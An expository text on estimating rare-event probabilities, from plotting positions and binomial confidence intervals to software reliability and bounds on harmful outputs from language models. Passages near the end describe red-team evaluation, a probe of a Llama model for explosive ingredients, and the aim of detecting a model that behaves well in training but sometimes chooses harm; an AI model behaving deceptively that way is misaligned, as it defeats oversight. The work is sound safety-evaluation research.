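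Makkonen and Pajari accept that the bias of least-squares fitting may give some reason to use other formulas when fitting a curve, but they object to plotting the resulting values as the probabilities of the sample. *An improved method of extreme value analysis*, a later paper by Makkonen and Tikanmäki, keeps m/(N+1) for the points and changes how the line is fitted. In their simulations, this method estimated extremes considerably better than existing methods, especially from small data sets. This suggests that the bias can be corrected in the fitting instead of in the plotting position, so there is little reason to give up either side's main claim. Researchers who forecast AI failures by fitting a line to the highest scores in a test set also have to choose where to correct this bias.

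### The case for the median

Mackay and Jonathan recommend the median because it gives consistent answers when the analyst changes scale. If half of all records have a true exceedance probability below 0.034, the same half have a return period above 29 events. Taking a logarithm or converting the probability into a loss in dollars also leaves the same record in the middle, because the records stay in order. Averages don't have this property, as the example with 0.01 and 0.09 showed.

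The most likely value also depends on whether we estimate the exceedance probability or the return period. For the largest of twenty events, the most likely true exceedance probability is zero, in the sense that the Beta(1, 20) density is highest there. The most likely return period, defined in the same way, is 10.5 events, which corresponds to an exceedance probability of about 10%.

For long records, the median return period of the observed maximum is about 1.44 times N, or 44% longer than the Weibull figure. The gap is smaller for the second-largest value, where the median is about 0.60 times N and the Weibull figure is 0.50 times N. The average return period of the second-largest value is N, twice the Weibull figure. For the largest value, the average is infinite, which Cook considered a reason to avoid return periods on plots. Makkonen and colleagues replied that return periods can't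 meaningfully be averaged. The median is finite and doesn't require averaging them.

The median suits a statement about what is typical of one record, such as "the true return period is as likely to be above 29 incidents as below". However, new maxima occur at an average rate of 1/21, or 4.8%, so an insurer that used the median of 3.4% to predict them would underestimate the rate on average.

### When plotting bias looks like model error

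Mackay and Jonathan note that analysts now fit lines on probability paper less often but still use plots to check models fitted in other ways. A poor choice of plotting position can make a good model look bad.

*Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, 2026) covers models in which the chance of an extreme value depends on the conditions, as the chance of a high wave might depend on the season and wind direction. To check such a model, an analyst divides the data into regions with similar conditions and compares the largest values in each region with the model's predictions. The comparison uses −ln q, where q is the exceedance probability, the model's probability of a value larger than the one observed.

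In a region with 100 observations, the Weibull formula assigns the largest a probability of 1/101, or 4.62 on this scale. But a perfect model gives the largest observation an average score of 5.19, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, which corresponds to a probability of about 1/179. The gap of 0.57 comes entirely from the plotting position and approaches Euler's constant as the number of observations grows. It makes the largest observation look rarer than it should, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that the model understates the chance of extreme values.

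The gap would be hard to notice in a single region because the score of the largest observation has a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than twice the gap. But averaging over 100 independent regions reduces the random error to about 0.13, less than a quarter of the gap. An analyst who trusted the average would then have strong statistical evidence against a correct model.

Mackay and colleagues propose two plots that avoid this error. One compares the scores with their exact expected values, which for this scale are simple sums like the one above. The other uses the beta distribution of each ranked probability to calculate how unusual each observation is, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a plotting position.

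### How much the choice matters for twenty incidents

For the insurer's largest loss, the five estimates range from Hazen's 0.025 to Weibull's 0.048, a factor of 1.9. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the true probability, whose 95% point is 54 times its 5% point. The true probability has a 40% chance of being below Hazen's estimate and a 62% chance of being below Weibull's, so all five estimates are near the middle of that range. One record of twenty incidents isn't enough to tell which formula is closest to the truth.

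More data would help, but Mackay and Jonathan's results show that the record must be around 200 times as long as the return period to estimate an exceedance probability with a 90% range whose top is only about 1.26 times its bottom. For a loss that one incident in 21 exceeds, the insurer would need about 4,200 incidents, which would take 525 years to collect at eight a year.

The choice matters more if the insurer uses the same formula for many products. Suppose it has 100 independent products, each with its own record of twenty incidents. On average, the next incident will set a new maximum for about 4.8 of them, while Hazen's formula predicts 2.5. Random errors largely cancel across the products, but the underestimate from Hazen's formula remains. The insurer should therefore use 1/(N+1) to predict how often losses will exceed past maxima, even if it uses another method to estimate how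 large those losses will be.

Some hydrologists doubt that searching for a correct formula is worthwhile. *Flood frequency analysis*, from a series on South African methods, describes a plotting position as mainly an "informative display of data" for comparing distributions, not an absolute measure of probability. It also states that every formula handles outliers badly because it uses only ranks.

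## How wide is the uncertainty around an exceedance frequency?

Two of the insurer's twenty losses were above $1 million, so the plain frequency estimate of the exceedance probability is 10%. To calculate a confidence interval around that estimate, we need to know how much the number of exceedances would vary between records if the true probability stayed the same.

Suppose the insurer fixed the $1 million threshold before it collected any data. Each incident then exceeds the threshold with some probability p. If the incidents are independent, their probabilities multiply, so one particular sequence with k exceedances among N incidents has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) such sequences, which gives

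chance of exactly k exceedances = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

The number of exceedances in a record follows a binomial distribution. If each incident has a 5% chance of being an exceedance, for example, 36% of twenty-incident records contain no exceedance, 38% contain one and 19% contain two.

The formula has three conditions. First, N must not depend on the results. A tester breaks this condition by starting again after every failure and reporting the first run of twenty passes. Even a system that fails one trial in five produces such a run after about 430 trials on average. Second, p must be the same for every incident. Third, the incidents must be independent, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that 1/(N+1) requires. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models in games, reports intervals a median of 4.1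 times wider when the calculation accounts for trials that share a prompt and a game.

The insurer collected incidents for 2.5 years and happened to get twenty, rather than fixing N in advance. The binomial formula still works if we take the twenty as given, provided that the number of incidents is independent of their size.

### Four intervals for the same count

The *Wald interval* is the textbook method. The plain frequency f varies between records with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), and about 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Since p is unknown, the Wald interval uses f in its place:

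f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

For two exceedances in twenty, this gives 10% ± 13%, so the lower end is negative, which is impossible for a probability. The result is worse with no exceedances, because f and the estimated standard deviation are both zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Like the plain frequency, this interval implies that a loss that hasn't happened yet can't happen.

Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard deviation from each candidate value of p instead of from f. It keeps every p for which

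(f − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/N

Solving this quadratic with z = 1.96 gives the two ends:

[f + z²/(2N) ± z × √(f(1 − f)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

With no exceedances, the condition reduces to p ≤ z²/(N + z²), which is 3.84/23.84 or 16.1%. The centre of the interval is a weighted average of f and one half. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes this as adding about four imaginary observations, half successes and half failures. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts Wilson's interval for testing agents that operate computers, because the Wald interval shrinks to zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails.

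The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the value of p at which a record has a 2.5% chance of containing k or fewer exceedances, and its lower end is the value at which a record has a 2.5% chance of containing k or more. Statisticians call it exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every value of p, although it is often wider than necessary.

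The *Beta interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior belief about p. The usual choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and also underlies Laplace's rule of succession. After k exceedances in N incidents, the updated belief is Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k), and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the Clopper-Pearson interval is equivalent to this one with the uniform prior removed.

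| Exceedances in 20 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 3.0% to 30.4% |

Apart from the Wald interval, the methods give similar upper limits. The lower limits differ more, by a factor of about nine for a single exceedance. The intervals for different counts also overlap heavily. A true probability of 5% is consistent with all three counts, so the insurer can't tell from twenty incidents whether a threshold with two exceedances is passed more often in the long run than one with none.

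### A weighted formula from hydrology

Some hydrology texts try to repair the Wald interval by making it lopsided. They work with the non-exceedance probability c, which is 1 − p, and give the ends as

lower = c − 2c × t × s

upper = c + 2(1 − c) × t × s

where s is √(c(1 − c)/N) and t comes from Student's t-distribution, a wider relative of the normal distribution for small samples. The usual example has 25 observations, a non-exceedance probability of 0.8 and 90% confidence. Then s is 0.08 and t is 1.71, so the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.85.

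If 20 of the 25 observations were below the threshold, the exact 90% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.92. The weighted formula skews the interval in the right direction but much too far. It puts the exceedance probability at 15% or more, when the data are consistent with 8%. The unweighted Wald interval with the same t runs from 0.66 to 0.94. It is closer to the exact interval than the weighted one at the upper end, and about as far off at the lower end.

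The formula does much worse for the largest losses in a record. If the insurer applies it to its largest loss, with 20/21 as the non-exceedance probability, the 90% interval for the exceedance probability runs from 4.0% to 20.4%, whatever the losses are. But the true exceedance probability of the largest of twenty independent losses follows a Beta(1, 20) distribution, so it falls inside that interval for only 43% of records and is below 4% for most of the others.

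### No exceedances, and the rule of three

An insurer or safety evaluator often needs only an upper bound. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas a one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% on one side and can therefore be lower. With no exceedances in N incidents, the exact upper bound U is the probability at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^N = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

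For twenty incidents, U is 13.9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for auditing a detector of AI-written text. The paper requires the auditor to fix the detector and the number of documents before seeing any results, and to draw the documents independently.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. For twenty incidents it gives 15%, a little above the exact figure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal version of this zero-failure bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. In those tests, 299 prompts with no harmful output are enough for an upper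 bound of 1%.

Similar rules exist for records with a few failures. When p is small and N is large, the number of exceedances nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, m = Np. The chance of k exceedances is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The upper bound on m is the value at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%, so we solve

- e^(−m) = 0.05 for no exceedances, which gives m = 3.00
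- e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05 for one, which gives m = 4.74
- e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05 for two, which gives m = 6.30

Dividing by N turns these into upper bounds on p.

| Exceedances | Poisson bound | Poisson bound for N = 20 | Exact bound for N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 23.7% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 31.5% | 28.3% |

The Poisson bounds are slightly too high for twenty incidents and almost exact for a thousand. They also suit yearly rates for the insurer's losses, because the insurer fixed the length of its record rather than the number of incidents. Two losses above $1 million in 2.5 years give an upper bound of 6.3/2.5, or 2.5 a year. The insurer has seen no losses above $3 million, so the bound for those is 3/2.5, or 1.2 a year. Multiplying the 13.9% bound by eight incidents a year gives a lower figure, 1.1, because that calculation treats the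 rate of eight as known.

Wilson's method is less suitable for a one-sided bound on a record without failures. With z = 1.645, the value for a one-sided 5% error rate, it gives an upper bound of 11.9% after twenty trials without a failure. But a system with a true failure rate of 12% would produce such a record about 8% of the time, so the bound is too low to guarantee 95% confidence. The exact bound does guarantee it and is just as easy to calculate.

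### Thresholds set by the data

The 13.9% bound is also the 95% point of the true exceedance probability of the observed maximum, because the same calculation gives both. This holds even though the observed maximum is not a threshold fixed in advance.

Suppose a single incident exceeds a fixed loss threshold with probability x. A record of N incidents has no exceedances when all N losses fall below the threshold, which happens with probability (1 − x)^N. The same records are those in which the largest observed loss has a true exceedance probability greater than x. Setting (1 − x)^N to 5% therefore gives the same upper bound on the exceedance probability for a fixed threshold with no exceedances and for the largest observed loss.

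The upper bounds also match at lower ranks. The second-largest loss, $1.1 million, has one loss above it, so the upper bound on its exceedance probability is the 21.6% in the table for one exceedance. The lower bounds differ. A fixed threshold with no exceedances could be beyond any possible loss, so its lower bound is zero. One incident has reached the observed maximum, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.26%.

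The guarantee holds for the observed maximum because the insurer can decide to use rank 1 before it sees any losses. It fails if the sizes of the losses determine the rank, for example when an analyst puts the threshold in the widest gap in the record or where the frequency looks most reassuring. The bounds for the largest and second-largest losses are each too low for 5% of records, but at least one is too low for 7.7%, so an insurer that calculates both and then picks one to publish could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

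The problem is worse when the bounds come from separate data. Mandap and colleagues give the chance of at least one error in K independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^K, where α is the error rate of each test. If the insurer calculates a 95% upper bound for each of ten independent products, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 40%. The lowest bound, which is the most attractive to advertise, is also more likely to be too low.

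An insurer that wants to choose its threshold later can divide the 5% error allowance among the candidates in advance. With three candidates, each gets 1.67%, and the bound for a clean record of twenty rises from 13.9% to 18.5%. All three bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the insurer can quote any of them. Mandap and colleagues use the same method to let a detector choose among several checks, and they stress that the shares must be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

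### How often the intervals contain the true rate

We can calculate coverage directly for a record of twenty observations. If the true exceedance probability is 5%, the Wald interval contains it for only 64% of records, mainly because it misses whenever a record has no exceedances. The Wilson and Beta intervals contain it for 92% of records, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for 98%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals contain the true accuracy for test sets of the sizes common in AI evaluation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was further from 95% for smaller sets. The coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

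They also found the Wald interval's failures in real results. On a 20-question benchmark in which a model spells out strings of letters by using one software tool per letter, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

This simulation provides little evidence about rare failures, because only about one in twenty of the simulated systems had a failure rate below 5%. It also favoured the Beta interval, because its prior was the same uniform distribution that generated the true accuracies. When Bowyer and colleagues generated accuracies from other distributions, the Beta intervals tended to be too wide for small test sets.

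In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test for the software package evalstats, using twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 simulated test sets for each combination of pass rate and test set size. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the full benchmark score.

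The comparison included the *bootstrap*, a popular method that draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of their averages. If a test set contains no failures, none of the new samples contains one either, so the basic bootstrap interval shrinks to the single point zero, as the Wald interval does.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Coverage with 15 trials | Coverage on real benchmarks |
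|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 91.0% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Beta | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

The lowest figures for the bootstrap and Wald intervals occur because both intervals collapse to zero width when a test set contains no failures. With a failure rate of 2% and ten trials, for example, this happens in 82% of test sets. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 trials and makes Wilson's interval the default in evalstats. The Clopper-Pearson interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average, but its coverage was never below the target.

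Anglin reached similar conclusions for software that sorts texts into categories, using samples of 10 to 250 texts and true accuracies from 50% to 95%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals were more accurate than the Wald and basic bootstrap intervals, which were again the least accurate.

Arawjo's and Anglin's simulations did not include failure rates below 2%, where Wilson's interval can do worse. With twenty trials, its coverage falls to 84% when the true rate is just under 0.9%. At that rate, any record with at least one failure gives an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. These errors overstate the risk, so they matter less to someone who needs a safe upper limit than to someone who wants an accurate range.

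### What 95% confidence does not mean

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of being inside the particular interval the insurer calculated, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read it that way.

An upper bound can be correct for nearly all the systems tested and still be wrong for most of those with clean records. Suppose that 99% of the systems sent to an evaluator fail one trial in five, the other 1% never fail, and the evaluator runs twenty trials on each. A system that fails one trial in five passes all twenty 1.2% of the time, so about 53% of the systems with clean records are of this kind. Their true failure rate is 20%, so the upper bound of 13.9% is too low for them. The method still keeps its guarantee, because it gives a wrong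 bound for only about 1.1% of all the systems tested.

The Beta interval gives a probability for the case at hand, but only if the prior is reasonable. Its uniform prior makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below, which few evaluators would believe about a product ready for sale. In the example above, the interval would mislead the evaluator just as badly, since its upper end for a clean record is 16.1%. An evaluator who knew how many bad systems to expect could use that as the prior and get the correct 53%.

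Mandap and colleagues warn that an upper bound calculated from a record with no failures is not a prediction that no errors will occur in the future. If the true exceedance probability equaled the insurer's upper bound of 13.9%, the next twenty incidents would have a 95% chance of including at least one exceedance.

### From a probability to a return period

To convert an interval for a probability into one for a return period, we divide one by each end and swap the results. The coverage stays the same, since a probability lies inside the first interval exactly when its return period lies inside the second. But the shape changes a great deal, because lowering a probability from 32% to 31% adds 0.1 incidents to the return period, whereas lowering it from 2% to 1% adds 50.

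For losses above $1 million, the estimated return period is 10 incidents. Taking reciprocals converts the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1.2% to 31.7% into a range of about 3 to 81 incidents, so the upper end is 71 incidents above the estimate and the lower end only 7 below it. At eight incidents a year, the range is about five months to ten years. The Wald interval can't be converted this way because its lower end is negative.

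With one exceedance, the estimated return period is 20 incidents and the exact interval runs from 4 to 790 incidents, or from six months to 99 years. The choice of method also matters much more here than it did for the probability. The three methods nearly agree on the shortest return period, but the longest is 790 incidents by Clopper-Pearson, 113 by Wilson and 85 by the Beta interval.

With no exceedances, the exact confidence interval for the return period has no upper limit. The insurer can say with 95% confidence that losses above $3 million have a return period of at least seven incidents, or about eleven months at the present rate. It can't tell from its record whether the true return period is two years or two thousand years.

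## How long a clean record does a very low failure rate need?

Evaluators often start from a claim, such as a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and want to know how many trials would support it. The zero-failure bound answers this if we fix the bound U and solve for the number of trials:

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − U)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A limit ten times lower always needs about ten times as many trials, but raising the confidence level adds fairly few. For the 1 in 1,000 limit, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of trials from 2,995 to 4,603.

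A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it lengthens the test.

| Claimed rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Before starting, the tester has to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742. A system that fails exactly 1 trial in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a 2.6% chance of failing once in it and then passing the extended test. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, so the tester can no longer claim 95% confidence.

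Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

A clean record can take a long time to collect when each trial is an incident. In the invented insurance record, the insurer would need 2,995 incidents below $3 million to claim that fewer than 1 incident in 1,000 costs more than that. At eight incidents a year, collecting them would take 374 years.

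### The limit from software reliability

Engineers met this problem when they began to put software in aircraft and nuclear plants. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered this target reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show that a system met the target.

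Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of such a clean run is e^(−λt₀). If the observer considers every value of λ equally plausible beforehand, the updated belief about λ has density t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

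When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a clean record supports only even odds of another clean period of the same length. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a record of a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of operation. The formula has the same form as N/(N+n), the chance that n new incidents set no new maximum.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They ask how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to give the program a 50% chance of surviving a million more hours after it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe that the program has a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. An observer who started with the vague prior would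 put the chance at 0.1% after the same test.

Avoiding priors doesn't help much. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence only that the mean time to failure is at least 334 hours.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

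Repairing faults as they appear shortens the testing needed to show a low failure rate less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault that makes the program worse. The only way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure, so an evaluator who wants a simple zero-failure bound has to restart the count of failure-free time after each repair.

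Butler and Finelli found one way around the limit, which is to run tests much faster than real use. If a system handles ten inputs a second and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is 1.14 million years. If it handles one input a day and each still takes a tenth of a second to test, the time falls to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight software can't be slowed down, but it is closer to the case of a language model, which can answer many test queries in parallel. Running three million test queries may therefore be practical, even though flying three million test flights is not.

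Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test can detect failures. For example, if a checker catches only half of all failures, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 5,990 trials that it marks as clean. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as 1 in 10,000 per use. The strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and on what evidence they can feasibly collect.

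### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

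The test needs more miles if some deaths occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive.

Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. According to its figures, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58, a gap much too large to be chance. Larger differences take fewer miles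 to demonstrate, so these results don't contradict the estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, reaches a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

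Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, but its published data allow a rough bound. With three serious crashes, the Poisson upper bound is 7.75 divided by the miles driven, or 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles. This bound also covers fatal crashes, which are a subset of serious ones, but it is nearly three times the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The data are therefore consistent with a fatal crash rate well below the national rate or somewhat above it.

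Waymo's total also combines many software releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each for a reliable comparison, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown quickly. Applying the combined rate to the current release means assuming that this release is at least as safe as the mix of releases that produced the record.

### Prior evidence

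Several methods could support a claim of a low failure rate with fewer trials, but each replaces the missing trials with an assumption. The most familiar assumption is a prior belief about the failure rate, based on other evidence such as how the developer's earlier products performed. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few evaluators could defend all of those numbers.

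*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The evaluator states one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits them but gives the least support to the claim. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials and is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because among systems that violate the claim, those are the likeliest to pass a test. After N clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

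0.9 × 0.99999^N / (0.9 × 0.99999^N + 0.1 × 0.999^N)

This reaches 95% after 755 trials, about a quarter of the 2,995 that the zero-failure bound requires. The reduction depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% or more | none |

The starting belief must also concern a stricter failure rate than the claim does. If the evaluator were 90% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the least favourable prior would give good and bad systems almost the same failure rate, close to 1 in 1,000. Both would pass tests equally often, so no number of clean trials would raise the evaluator's confidence above 90%.

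The last row of the table shows that a prior can determine the whole conclusion, which is the main objection to this approach. Even in the 90% case, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief, since 755 clean trials alone support a bound of only about 1 in 250. The belief also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose previous products all met their targets, and use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next one will too. Eight successes out of eight give 9/10, or 90%. But showing with 95% confidence that one product fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 clean trials, so eight products would need about 2.4 million. The new product must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

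One reply is that those 2.4 million trials may already exist. Earlier products in use for years can build up far more exposure than any test, provided that someone would have noticed the failures. The calculation also shows how much the result depends on the prior, so a reader who would start at 50% can see that 755 trials are not enough. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that doubts about assumptions exist whether or not anyone states them, and that expressing them as probabilities makes disagreements easier to settle. These replies justify using a prior when a large record supports it, but not when it is based only on confidence in the developer's methods.

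### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws samples from a substitute system that fails often, then corrects for the difference between it and the real system. If the real system produces a particular output with probability P and the substitute produces it with probability Q, each failure sampled from the substitute gets weight P/Q. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the real system's failure rate.

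Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, while a version without safety training gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then has an average weight of 1/100,000. A thousand samples from that version contain about a hundred harmful answers, so the estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. The real model would take a million queries on average to produce one harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Angell and colleagues, which uses unsafe versions of language models.

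The estimate depends on the substitute readily producing every kind of failure that matters in the real system. Suppose the substitute is an unsafe version of the model, and half of the real model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives. A thousand samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be one in two million when the true rate is one in a million. Nothing in the samples would reveal the error, because the failures they do contain would still produce a stable estimate.

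### Estimates from inside the model

Some researchers hope to estimate failure rates without finding any failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a method that might do this. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and calculates the resulting distribution of activations at each layer in turn. The last layers are a second network that detects catastrophic outputs, so the final result is the probability that this network flags an output as catastrophic.

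The exact distributions are too complicated to calculate, so each layer needs an approximation. The simplest treats the activations as normally distributed and tracks only their averages and how they vary together. Another treats them as a sum of independent features. For example, if the detector raises an alarm only when an output is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

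This estimate replaces the missing data with an assumption about how the activations behave together. If a single rare kind of input, appearing once in a million queries, made the output extreme in all 20 ways, the true probability would be at least one in a million. Butler and Finelli criticised the same step in software reliability, where engineers ran several separately written programs and took a majority vote. In one of their examples, each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if two programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the independence assumption will make the system look over 300 times safer than it is. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that joint failures were much more frequent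 than they would have been if the versions failed independently.

The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates could still help detect a model that behaves well in training but would sometimes choose to cause harm. Such a model should have a much higher catastrophe rate than one that could cause harm only by accident. However, an approximation fitted to typical activations may ignore features that matter only in rare cases, and the center reports that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both worked on the project, later compared the two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling again did better, though both beat ordinary sampling.

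### Bounds from output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact chance of that answer, even if the model would almost never produce it. Nazeri and colleagues use this to find a minimum failure rate for a given prompt. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches where the model's activations resemble those of harmful answers, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it.

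In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 5.2%. With the same budget and settings, a tree search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. This refutes a claim that the probability for that prompt is less than 1 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of answers to do the same.

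The bound has no sampling error, but it relies on the checker that decides which answers are harmful. In this experiment, the checker only looked for the names of three chemicals. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next, so the search can count a whole branch at once. The result applies to only one prompt, whereas a deployed model receives many.

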